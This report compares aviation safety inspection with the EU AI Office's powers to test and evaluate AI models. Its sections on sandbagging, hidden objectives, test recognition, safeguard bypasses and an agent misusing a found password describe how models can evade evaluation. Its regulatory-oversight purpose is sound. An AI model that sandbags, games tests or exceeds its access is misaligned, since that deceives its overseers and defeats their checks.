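A ramp check can also show that a company's documents don't match what its staff do, and it gives some evidence of whether they follow the rules. In 2025, inspectors recorded 146 findings of mechanics who had not done required work or had not followed the instructions for it, and two of log entries for work that nobody had done. In another 30 cases, flight crew did not know their company's approved procedures.

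The inspector sees one aircraft and crew for less than an hour, and cannot see whether safety staff analysed earlier defects, whether managers paid for the remedy or whether anyone checked that it worked. With some luck, an operator with a poor safety system can still present a clean aircraft. Repeated findings on different aircraft are much stronger evidence of a poor system than a finding on one, although the home authority still has to visit the company to learn the cause.

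### Testing a public model without telling the provider

A model developed in San Francisco reaches customers in Brussels over the internet, so the AI Office can examine it there much as Austria examines a foreign aircraft. Officials can open ordinary accounts, pay for access and test the version that customers use. They can use the provider's chatbot or the API it sells to developers, which gets them closer to the model.

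Such a test can show how the product responded to particular inputs on particular dates, and whether its behaviour changed between two tests. It can also check a provider's claims about its safeguards. For instance, a provider might claim in its Model Report that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with breaking into computer networks. Officials might then send 500 varied requests of this kind and find that 20 get through. If the claim were true for these requests, about five would get through on average, and the chance of 20 or more would be less than one in a million.

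The claim could still be true for the requests the provider tested, which may have been easier to block. Officials could check this by entering the sample inputs from the Model Report. If the public version repeatedly answers inputs that the model refused in the report, the provider has probably changed the model or its safeguards since the test.

A failed safeguard, like a worn tyre, is direct evidence of the product's condition but only indirect evidence of how the company follows its safety framework. The testers may never have tried the kind of request that got past the safeguard, managers may have known about the weakness and launched anyway, or engineers may have loosened a filter after customers complained. The Office needs test logs and records of launch decisions to find out which happened. Austria can pass its findings to a foreign airline's home authority, but no authority in the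 United States certifies model developers and routinely inspects their premises.

A good result for the product does not show that the model behind it is safe, because a filter may be blocking dangerous answers that the model could produce, and a user may later find a way past the filter. Officials also cannot buy access to a model that only the company's staff can use, even if the company's framework sets rules for such models.

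A test without notice is also harder to cheat. Volkswagen used software that detected official laboratory tests and reduced its cars' emissions during them. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring the cars on ordinary roads. AI providers monitor their customers for misuse, so they may block a tester's account if it sends hundreds of requests for malware. That would interrupt the test but also be evidence that the monitoring works.

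The Office needs no special power to use a product as any customer may, and its general monitoring power in Article 89 is enough for ordinary tests. Testing under a false identity is more difficult, because the power to use one covers AI systems but not models. To test a model through the API, officials could use their own names, hire an outside laboratory or buy access from a cloud company that resells the model.

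Providers' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A provider could close the accounts of officials who try this and complain that they broke the contract. It might also argue that a large series of tests is an evaluation under Article 92, which requires the Office to consult the AI Board first. That argument is fairly weak, because Article 92 concerns access that the Office can compel, and researchers test public models without any such power.

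The results could justify a request for records or help the Office decide which model to evaluate formally. The Commission would still need that formal evaluation before requesting measures against a systemic risk under Article 93. The Office would need the provider's cooperation, or formal access under Article 92, to examine the model without the filters that customers encounter.

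## Evaluating a model: grounds, levels of access and experts

Officials who test a chatbot from an ordinary account reach the model only through the provider's filters. To test the model without those filters, the AI Office can use Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets it evaluate the model and require the provider to give it access. The European Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

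The Commission took comments on the draft implementing regulation from 12 March to 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Industry associations and campaigners for stricter rules disagreed about how far officials should be able to look inside a model.

### Two grounds for an evaluation

Under the European Commission's text of Article 92, the Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to assess whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office therefore has to request documents first and be able to explain what information they lacked.

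Suppose the San Francisco company from the earlier example claims in its Model Report that its new model can't break into a well-defended network without human help. The Office requests the test logs and finds that testers stopped every attempt after 20 minutes. No document can show what the model would have done in three hours, so the Office has a good reason to run the test itself.

The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level. This ground covers only models with systemic risk. The Office doesn't have to request information first, so this ground will usually be the quicker one for the most capable models. Article 92 mentions a qualified alert from the scientific panel as a typical reason for an evaluation, but the words "in particular" allow others, such as an incident report or a worrying result from tests of the public version.

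### Consultation, dialogue and the access decision

Article 92 requires the Office to consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. The Board can advise against the evaluation but can't veto it. The article sets no deadline for the Board's advice, so the consultation may delay the evaluation by some weeks.

The Office may then open a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk. Officials can use the dialogue to learn which versions of the model exist and which systems they run on, so that they can request the right access later. But Article 92 doesn't oblige the provider to answer in the dialogue. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted to make the dialogue compulsory because the provider's explanations might make more intrusive access unnecessary. The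 Commission left it optional, as in the Act.

Next, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access. The decision must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline for providing access and the fines for refusing it. It must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access.

Before the first test, the provider therefore learns why officials want to examine the model. This is fair, because the company could hardly challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. But if the reasons include malware, engineers can strengthen the model's safeguards against it before access begins. Customers would benefit, but the evaluation would no longer reflect the model they had been using. The Office can limit this problem by testing the public version before it sends the decision, and by requesting access to a particular version identified by its date.

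The provider must give access "without undue delay" and within a time limit that the Commission sets in each decision and can extend. This is the deadline for access to begin, and the regulation sets no minimum duration for the evaluation. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk. He was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The Commission can still set a suitable duration in each decision, as one of the conditions of access.

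A provider that thinks the terms are unlawful can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision. According to PPC Land (2026), the Dutch business association AI & Partners objected that the draft gave companies no way to contest the terms before they had to comply. The adopted text doesn't provide one either.

### What each form of access reveals

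Article 2 of the implementing regulation requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. It lists several forms of access that the Commission may request, alone or together.

An API allows officials to send inputs and record outputs automatically, so they can measure how often something happens. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 1,000, officials need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each session is a two-hour cyber task, the tests take five days with 50 sessions running at once, but 50 days if the provider allows only five at once. The access decision may therefore set minimum requirements for speed and volume.

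Officials who test a model through an API can't see why it gave an answer. If it doesn't write a program to attack a network, it may lack the skill, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer.

The regulation next lists "internal access" without defining it. The term most naturally means access through the interfaces that the provider's own staff use, which may offer versions without filters and the model's full written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but customers often see only a summary. An evaluator who reads the steps might discover that the model found the weakness in the network and deliberately left it out of its answer. The steps are useful evidence, though they don't always show everything that influenced the answer.

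Source code shows how the provider built the software around the model, including filters, hidden instructions and the program that scores its tests. In the San Francisco example, officials might find that the program counts every timed-out attempt as a failure. The low cyber score would then partly reflect the 20-minute limit. BSA wanted to remove source code from the list because it saw little benefit in such access and feared that competitors might obtain the code. But Article 92 itself mentions source code, so the Commission had little reason to leave it out.

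The code that runs two models can be almost identical even if one is far more dangerous, because a model's abilities are in its weights. With access to the weights, evaluators can measure the model's internal activity as it runs, or train it further. If a model refuses to write malware, they can train it on examples of compliance, as someone who stole the weights could, and see what it can do once it stops refusing.

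Evaluators can't tell from the weights alone how the company runs the model. With access to the hosting infrastructure, they can compare digital fingerprints of the files to check that customers use the version the evaluators tested. They can also see which networks the model can reach and which staff accounts can change it. Both are relevant to the cybersecurity duty in Article 55.

The last item is access to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction with the model. The regulation doesn't define "system state" either. For an agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps, it would probably include the agent's memory, the files it has opened and the results its tools have returned. Evaluators could pause the agent when it makes a choice, change one part of this state and let it continue.

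Suppose the agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to get into another computer. Evaluators return to the moment before it used the password, add a notice that the password is off limits and run the rest of the task 100 times. If the agent still uses the password in 30 runs, the lack of a stated rule can't be the only reason it does so.

BSA argued that Article 92 allows officials to evaluate a model but not to intervene in it, and that "modify" might let them alter a model that customers are using. Evaluators can avoid altering that model by working on a separate copy. The adopted wording also ties the changes to an interaction with the model, so it doesn't give officials general permission to reconfigure the provider's service. Without the power to change anything, they couldn't run the password experiment.

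### Employee-level access and obstacles to testing

Under the regulation, the access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees ...". Officials therefore don't need to know a company's tools in advance. If the company's researchers have a program that displays the activity inside the model, the Commission can ask for it too, and the company can't easily claim that such access is impossible.

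AI & Partners called this an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". It has a point, since a company that lets 500 engineers handle the weights would have to give more access than a company that lets five. But the Commission may ask either company for more access than its staff have, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. A system that automatically closes the accounts of people who ask for malware would be such a constraint. A contract that let the provider approve the results before officials saw them would probably be another.

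Uuk wanted the regulation to guarantee access to model versions both with and without safeguards, since safeguards can hide what a model can do. The adopted text doesn't mention versions without safeguards, but the ban on constraints gives the Commission a good argument for access to them when a filter blocks answers the Commission needs to study.

### Switching off the provider's logs

The Commission may require the provider to disable logging that could record officials' access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If the provider could read the test questions, it could train the next version of the model on them. That version would score well on the same tests without necessarily being safer. The provider could also see which risks interested the officials and prepare its defence before they finished.

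CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, replied that providers need logs to notice intruders. It considered the power incompatible with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 and possibly with data protection and financial rules. BSA added that without logs a company can't check whether officials used their access only for the stated purpose. BSA proposed that both sides agree on a logging protocol.

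The security objection is serious. If someone stole the weights during an evaluation, a provider without logs would struggle to find out how. But the Commission may disable logs only as far as necessary, so a compromise is possible. The provider could record who connects and how much data leaves its systems, while the Commission keeps the test questions and answers in a separate log that the provider can't read.

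If the tests run on the provider's servers, officials must also trust the provider to switch the logging off. They could avoid this by testing in one of the Commission's own secure environments, but that would require moving the weights there, which creates a larger security risk.

### How results depend on access

Before the AI Office had any powers, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors could find more faults if they could examine a model's weights or read about its training as well as query it. They based this on the known strengths and weaknesses of testing methods, and didn't have teams with different access audit the same model.

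*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether teams could discover a model's hidden objective. Researchers led by the AI company Anthropic trained the model to give answers that it expected the scoring system in its training to reward, even if they were worse for the user. For example, it put chocolate into recipes where chocolate didn't belong. Four teams that knew nothing about this objective had three days to look for problems. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

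This result supports deeper access, but it comes from one experiment with four teams and one specially trained model. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Article 2 lists weights but not training data. The list is open-ended, so the Commission could try to include the data in a request for access. Alternatively, it could ask for the relevant records under Article 91.

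*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) showed that deeper access doesn't guarantee a correct result. "Sandbagging" means deliberately doing badly on a test. Researchers, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones did. Tests of inputs and outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that measured activity inside the model were more promising but still unreliable.

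Further training was better at bringing out the hidden ability. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This is a limited problem for the AI Office, because an official assessing a risk mainly needs to know what the model can do.

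Outside evaluators have rarely had this kind of access. Uuk cites a January 2026 study by Charnock and colleagues, which found that evaluators usually work through an API and can't examine weights or internal activity. He also quotes METR, which warned that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, without access to the model's internal reasoning. METR's warning means that the evaluation couldn't rule out sandbagging, not that o3 did it.

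### Models that recognise tests

An evaluation can also mislead if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and conversations from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and had models estimate how likely each one was to be a test. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher estimate about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

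Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models at the time, and more capable models have since replaced it. Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless. The danger is that a model follows the rules only when it is being tested, or hides an ability that would lead officials to restrict it.

Several forms of access in Article 2 help evaluators deal with models that recognise tests. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation seems artificial. If they can modify the system state, they can replace an obviously invented company name with a realistic one and compare the results. If they have the weights, they can look for internal activity associated with recognising a test and suppress it. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. A model may still recognise tests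 in ways that nobody has thought to look for.

### Independent experts

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It will probably need them, because the Office's own safety team is small. It can select them through a public call, from a standing list based on such a call, through procurement, or directly from the scientific panel.

Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint panel members to evaluate models. CCIA Europe objected to direct appointments from the panel, arguing that the Act doesn't give the panel this task. Its concern about impartiality is stronger, because an expert who signed an alert about a model might want the evaluation to confirm the alert. The panel is large enough for the Commission to choose someone who wasn't involved in the alert.

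When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

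These rules are looser than in some older fields. According to Uuk, the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. He accepted that AI evaluation is too new for such strict rules and proposed letting people move directly from providers to evaluation work until August 2028. He also proposed barring experts from joining a provider for 12 months after their appointment, but the Commission did not adopt that restriction. It might have deterred some good candidates, but a declaration of interests does not address the conflict of interest of an expert who hopes the company will hire them next year.

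The provider may send reasoned observations if it doubts an expert's independence or expertise. The Commission can end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt, or if their security measures fail. A provider therefore can't delay an evaluation just because it dislikes the expert. The clause about observations refers to the wrong paragraph of the regulation, but a court would probably correct this obvious error.

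Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain appropriate security throughout their appointment. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess whether they have security protocols or access to someone else's. CCIA Europe wanted to make such protocols an absolute condition and to require experts to delete sensitive data afterwards. The regulation covers deletion by applying Article 78(2) of the AI Act to experts. They may therefore request only strictly necessary data, and must protect it against cyberattack and delete it when they no longer need it.

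### What changed between the draft and the adopted text

Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* and PPC Land describe the March draft. The Commission made several procedural concessions to companies in the adopted text but kept every form of access on the list.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Adopted text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of access | No explicit link to the purpose of the evaluation | Access must be appropriate to the objectives |
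| Employee-level access | One item on the list | May include all employee levels and more |
| Time for giving access | "Timely and effective" | Without undue delay, within a set limit |
| Logging | Provider may have to disable and remove it | Provider may have to disable it |
| Experts' past contracts | With the provider, over 12 months | With any provider, over at least 12 months |
| Experts' declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
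| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal procedure | Reasoned observations |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

Uuk also asked the Commission to publish summaries of its findings, with trade secrets removed. The regulation doesn't require this, so the public may never learn that an evaluation took place or what it found.

The Commission kept a disputed power to order interim measures. Before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, it can keep a model off the market if the risk of serious harm is urgent and there appears to be a breach. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act provides for such orders only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation can't create new powers. The argument is strong because Articles 88 to 94 don't mention interim measures. If a court accepted it, the Commission would have to use its power under Article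 93 to restrict or withdraw the model. Uuk wanted to extend interim measures to the period after proceedings open, which would have made the legal problem larger.

### Trade secrets and stolen weights

CCIA Europe wanted API access to come first and other forms to be a last resort, because weights and source code are valuable secrets. Article 92 doesn't rank the forms of access. But officials may request only strictly necessary data, so they can't demand the weights if they could answer their question through an API. In the San Francisco example, they could start with longer cyber tests through an unfiltered API and ask for the weights only if the model seemed to be performing below its ability.

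BSA warned that criminals and foreign states want to steal model weights, citing a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that listed 38 ways to attack them. BSA also feared that governments with weaker legal protections would copy the EU's demand. Those governments can already demand weights from companies operating in their countries, but the EU's example might make such demands harder to refuse.

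BSA itself suggested reducing the risk of theft by letting evaluators work in a secure environment that the developer controls. Evaluators could measure the model's internal activity and train a temporary copy there without taking anything away. The regulation allows this because it requires access to the weights, not their transfer to Brussels. BSA still wanted the Commission to remove third-party access to weights from the text, and pointed out that the Code of Practice doesn't require such access. But the Code describes evaluations that providers arrange themselves, and doesn't limit what the Commission may do under Article 92.

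Many providers rent their hosting infrastructure from a cloud company and may have no right to let officials examine it. BSA asked the Commission to limit access to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, but the adopted text has no such limit. A provider could reasonably argue that it can't grant access it doesn't have. If a provider has published a model's weights, the Office can download them and run the model itself, so it needs access to the provider's servers only to learn how the provider's own service works.

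Companies also want to know how safely the Commission would keep their secrets. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when journalists asked in May 2026 how the Commission would protect access to advanced models, a spokesman promised only that it would take the necessary precautions. The implementing regulation's detailed confidentiality rules apply only to information obtained for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An evaluation can take place before any such proceedings, when the main protection comes from Article 78 and EU officials' general duty of secrecy. CCIA Europe had asked for a specific cybersecurity provision, and given the value of the model weights, the Commission would have been wise to include one.

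### Whether "the model" includes records, tools and staff

Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". The AI Office therefore has to ask whether this includes the minutes of a launch meeting, the company's internal tools or a conversation with its engineers. Aviation inspectors have a right of access to both aircraft and training records, so they don't need to ask whether a training record is part of an aircraft.

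The Commission has some arguments for reading its power of access to a model widely. It may evaluate a model to assess compliance with the whole Act, including the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and nobody can judge from the model alone how a company assessed a risk. Article 92(5) also requires the provider to "supply the information requested". Employees can normally open test logs and project files, so employee-level access might seem to include these.

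The narrower reading, under which the power covers the model but not records, fits the text better. The implementing regulation treats employee-level access as a form of access to the model, and Article 2(4) refers to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned", which do not include minutes of a meeting. Article 92(5) mentions supplying information, but lawmakers probably copied that phrase from Article 91, and the next sentence refers to "the access requested". Article 92 mentions internal procedures only as a subject for the optional dialogue. In any case, an implementing regulation couldn't extend the Act's power to records.

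Internal tools are easier to include, because Article 92 mentions "technical means and tools". That phrase should cover software for running or examining the model, but not every program the company uses.

| What officials want | Available under Article 92? | Other route |
|---|---|---|
| Software that displays activity inside the model | Yes | None needed |
| The provider's test program and scoring code | Probably | Article 91 |
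| Logs of the provider's tests before launch | Doubtful | Article 91 |
| Minutes of the launch decision | No | Article 91 |
| An interview with the engineer who ran the tests | No | Voluntary, for example in a structured dialogue |

An evaluation can still indicate how well a company follows its safety framework. Suppose the San Francisco company's framework promises that testers will try hard to bring out a model's full abilities. The Model Report gives a success rate of 4% on the cyber tasks, but the Office repeats them on the same version of the model and gets 35%. The difference is strong evidence that the company tested poorly, but officials wouldn't know whether the testers lacked skill, ran out of time before the launch or followed an order to stop early.

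In the framework, the company also promises not to widen the model's access to company computers until the tests are finished. Evaluators with access to the hosting infrastructure can see what the model may access now and perhaps when someone changed its permissions. They need the approval record to learn who approved the change and what that person knew about the tests. If the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can request that record under Article 91 on the same day as the access decision.

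### No announced evaluation so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92. It doesn't have to announce one, so a confidential evaluation may have begun. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes an evaluation as a possible next step if the answers to the August requests are insufficient.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU "is investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. But the known formal steps were requests for information, and according to ECO, Virkkunen still described investigations in November as something the Commission could open.

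In May, before the Office's powers took effect, OpenAI offered the Commission voluntary access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to an agreement, according to The Decoder. A provider that offers access voluntarily can choose the version and the conditions, whereas the Commission sets them under Article 92.

The Office is preparing for more thorough evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The term usually refers to evaluations by people who work inside a company alongside its staff. Article 92 doesn't give the Office a right to place anyone there, so it would need the provider's agreement.

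## Finding out whether the safety system is followed

Tests of an aircraft or a model reveal little about how a company's staff make decisions. To learn that, aviation inspectors assess the safety management system (SMS) in use by comparing records with interviews and with their own observations of ordinary work. The AI Office can obtain many records of this kind but has no right to interview staff or observe them. Even with wide access to Southwest Airlines and Boeing, FAA inspectors missed serious problems for years.

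### EASA's four levels

Inspectors who use EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017) take one feature of an SMS at a time, such as the system for reporting hazards, and decide which of four levels it has reached:

- Present: the operator has described the feature in its documents.
- Suitable: the feature fits the operator's size, complexity and risks.
- Operating: staff use the feature and it produces results.
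- Effective: the feature achieves its purpose and makes the operation safer.

A reporting system is present if the manual explains how to file a report and how soon the safety office must deal with it. It is operating if staff file reports and hear back about what the airline did. To call it effective, inspectors need evidence that managers act on reports promptly and that staff trust the system. One sign of trust is that people report their own mistakes, including those nobody else saw.

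The first three levels correspond to whether a safety document exists, whether it is adequate and whether the company follows it. The fourth is harder to reach, because staff can follow a procedure for years without making anything safer.

EASA advises authorities to issue a certificate only if every process is present and suitable. Inspectors can largely check this from documents. All processes should be operating by the end of the first planning cycle. An authority should extend the cycle beyond 24 months only if the main processes, such as hazard identification and compliance monitoring, are also effective.

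Inspectors raise a finding if a process is not operating. If the process operates but isn't effective, EASA recommends only an observation, which is a suggestion for improvement. An airline that collects 500 hazard reports a year and learns nothing from them could therefore avoid a finding on its reporting system. It would still have to correct any breach of a specific rule, such as the limits on crews' working hours.

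EASA updated the tool in 2023. Its *Management System Assessment Tool* web page warns inspectors not to use the tool as a checklist, since complying with the rules doesn't necessarily mean being safe. But without a checklist, two inspectors may grade the same airline differently. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group, whose members include EASA and the FAA, publishes a similar tool. Its *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019) recommends assessment by teams that have trained in interviewing and practised on real cases, because the judgements may be subjective.

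The FAA assesses the design of an airline's system separately from its performance. In a design assessment, inspectors check whether the system's design meets the standards for approval. In a performance assessment, they check whether the system works as the regulations intend and keeps risk at an acceptable level, as the FAA (2019) explained in a notice to its inspectors.

### Following one pilot's report

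Suppose a first officer at the invented airline with 40 aircraft reports a mistake. Pilots calculate engine power and take-off speeds for a particular runway. Just before departure, the airport switched the flight to a shorter runway, and the crew nearly took off with the figures for the longer one. An inspector picks this report from the safety office's list and reconstructs what happened next:

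1. The safety office received the report on 3 March, removed the pilot's name and replied within the airline's ten-day limit.
2. An analyst searched six months of flight data. Of 900 take-offs after a late runway change, 18 crews had used the wrong figures, or 2%.
3. The analyst rated the risk as too high to accept. The director of flight operations, who has the authority to decide at that level, approved a new control: after a runway change, both pilots must recalculate separately and compare results before take-off.
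4. The airline changed its manual on 1 June, briefed its crews and added late runway changes to simulator training.
5. In December, the analyst searched the next six months of data and found 6 wrong calculations in 900 take-offs.

If the new procedure had made no difference, each of the 24 errors would have been equally likely to fall in either period. The chance that six or fewer would fall in the second would then be about 1%, so the improvement is probably real. The inspector would still ask whether anything else changed in June, such as the software on the pilots' tablets.

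If the airline had stopped after the fourth step, its process would have been operating, but nobody would have known whether it was effective. Counting pilots' reports would have been a poor substitute for the flight data, because a fall in reports might mean that crews made fewer mistakes or that they had stopped reporting them.

### Interviews and observation

An inspector can ask people at several ranks about the same report. The first officer can say whether the reply was useful, and the analyst can say whether anyone pressed for a lower risk rating. The director should be able to explain which alternatives the airline rejected and why. The accountable manager should know, without having to look it up, that late runway changes are a significant risk. EASA also advises inspectors to interview staff representatives about whether the airline treats people fairly after an honest mistake.

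Line captains are especially useful to interview because they had no part in writing the procedure. If the director says crews always recalculate, and three captains say they do so only when there is time, the inspector has found a gap that is not in any document. People may repeat the manual because they fear their employer, so identical answers are weaker evidence than they seem.

The inspector can then watch crews from the cockpit, but may wait a long time to see a late runway change. If the airline makes 36,000 flights in six months, 900 late runway changes amount to one in 40 flights. An inspector who rides on eight flights has only an 18% chance of seeing one. Crews are also likely to be more careful with an inspector behind them. The inspector can therefore also attend a simulator session and check data from flights that nobody observed.

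Observation works better for routine tasks. An inspector in the hangar on a night shift can see things that a completed task card doesn't show: whether mechanics open the card before they start, whether they sign for each step as they finish it or for every step at the end of the shift, and whether they explain unfinished work to the next shift.

### Southwest Airlines

In 2018, a hotline complaint and an engine failure that killed a passenger led the US Department of Transportation's inspector general to examine how the FAA supervised Southwest. The resulting report, *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020), is based on an audit that ran from July 2018 to December 2019. Auditors reviewed records and flight data and interviewed FAA officials, airline staff and union representatives.

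One problem was that Southwest's figures for the weight of loaded aircraft were often wrong. US rules require airlines to give pilots accurate figures because an aircraft may handle dangerously if its weight or balance is outside the limits. Southwest's ground staff counted bags by hand. After the FAA learned of the errors in January 2018, the airline agreed to audit a quarter of its daily flights and investigate any error above 300 pounds (136 kg). Between March 2018 and July 2019, there were more than 4,000 errors of at least that size. Between 7 and 24 errors each month exceeded 1,500 pounds, and the largest was nearly 7,000 pounds.

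The FAA had these numbers, but its inspectors did not make sure that the airline had investigated the errors. The principal inspector accepted Southwest's argument that the risk was low, and the FAA closed its investigation without a penalty. The inspector general concluded that the FAA had let the airline use its SMS as a substitute for obeying the rule.

Southwest had also acquired 88 used aircraft, mainly from foreign airlines. The FAA had authorised representatives to approve aircraft on its behalf, and they cleared 71 of these on the day of the repair station's inspection. The whole approval process normally takes three to four weeks. To meet the airline's timetable, the representatives relied on its summaries instead of examining the maintenance records. A later review of the paperwork found 360 major repairs that the airline had not known about. By October 2019, Southwest had inspected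 39 of the aircraft thoroughly, and 24 of those had undocumented, unverifiable or nonconforming repairs. Those 24 had made over 150,000 passenger flights.

Inspectors also did not ask for Southwest's risk assessment before approving what one FAA manager called the biggest change in pilot training in decades. If they had asked, they would have learned that the airline had not done one.

Some officials suspected that Southwest's practice differed from its documents. Auditors interviewed 46 oversight staff, and 28 had concerns about the airline's safety culture. One said that what the airline put on paper "never seems to get done the way they wrote it". But the FAA had given inspectors no guidance on assessing culture, and managers said they could not consider culture when Southwest applied to fly to Hawaii.

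Later investigations suggest that better guidance would not have been enough. According to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal employees, whistleblowers alleged that FAA officials had knowingly permitted unsafe practices. The FAA's own audit office found mismanagement and a lack of oversight among the responsible managers. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* reports that investigators confirmed that inspectors had faced intimidation and that senior FAA leaders had a "cozy" relationship with the airline's chief executive.

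### Boeing's factories

The FAA inspects Boeing's factories and suppliers much as it inspects airlines. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examines this work. Between July 2022 and August 2024, the office's auditors visited the 737 and 787 assembly lines, analysed FAA and company records, and interviewed inspectors, managers and people who had complained.

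In three years the FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, although its policy required only 54. But inspectors largely chose what to audit based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor. They rarely came unannounced and typically worked during the first shift from Monday to Friday, although some tasks, such as pressurising aircraft, took place on other shifts. Final assembly of the two models involves over 6,800 processes, so even if every audit had covered a different one, the FAA would have seen fewer than 5% of them. It kept no complete list of the processes it had audited and could not calculate how often they went wrong.

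Inspectors also treated similar faults as unrelated. They recorded 107 breaches of inspection and testing rules at the 737 plant and classified only three as systemic. One of the faults they called isolated was in work instructions that Boeing used for every aircraft. Boeing did not have to look for the underlying cause of a fault classified as isolated.

Boeing introduced an SMS after a 2015 settlement with the FAA. The FAA approved the SMS manual in 2020. It audited the SMS once, in June 2021, six months after it came into use, and found no breaches. Yet Boeing's system for recording manufacturing faults was not connected to its SMS, so the people managing safety risks did not automatically learn from those faults. In EASA's terms, the SMS was present, but the FAA had done little to find out whether it was effective.

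In August 2023, FAA officials proposed letting Boeing employees resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new aircraft, a task the agency had taken back. The official who drafted the request thought quality had steadily improved. But the inspector general analyzed that official's data and found that quality had declined for the 737. The average final inspection found nearly three more problems in July 2023 than in December 2020. On 5 January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737-9 in flight.

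The FAA then ordered a six-week audit of the 737 Max production lines and supply chain, which the Congressional Research Service (2024) described as comprehensive. The New York Times reported in March 2024, citing an FAA presentation, that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 audits of its production processes and that Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, had failed 7 of 13. The law had not changed since the routine audits, but this time the FAA sent a larger team with a definite plan.

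### Access that inspectors did not use

Most of these failures happened because the FAA did not use the access it had. It could have read Southwest's risk assessments, visited Boeing at night and requested its data on which areas and shifts produced the most rework. Stronger inspection powers would not have helped where an FAA office accepted the company's explanation.

In a few cases, a lack of information hindered the FAA. Boeing left out details that the FAA needed to judge complaints of undue pressure on employees who inspected aircraft on the agency's behalf. The FAA had to request the details in writing, and took an average of 335 days to close the 14 cases it completed. Inspectors also didn't know about all the smaller companies that supplied Boeing's suppliers. For some sections of the 787's fuselage, Boeing couldn't find a record of the first inspection, which should have shown whether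 the production process worked.

The FAA has since changed some of its practices. It accepted all 11 recommendations on Southwest and all 16 on Boeing, and appointed new managers to the Southwest office in 2019. It also halted the expansion of 737 Max production and put more inspectors in the Renton factory, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Manufacturers must have an SMS by May 2027. Inspectors evaluate these systems using FAA forms, on which they record, among other things, whether the accountable executive understands safety problems and directs the response to them. However, they complete the safety policy form in the FAA's *AIR Evaluation Data Collection Tool (DCT)* (2024) by reviewing information the company provides.

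FAA researchers have proposed new answer options that would let inspectors record concerns about an airline's culture during ordinary surveillance. But in July 2025 the FAA removed questions about controls and process measurement from the forms it uses to assess performance. The change may avoid repeating questions that inspectors ask when they review the SMS. If inspectors don't ask those questions in that review, the FAA will know less about how airlines work in practice.
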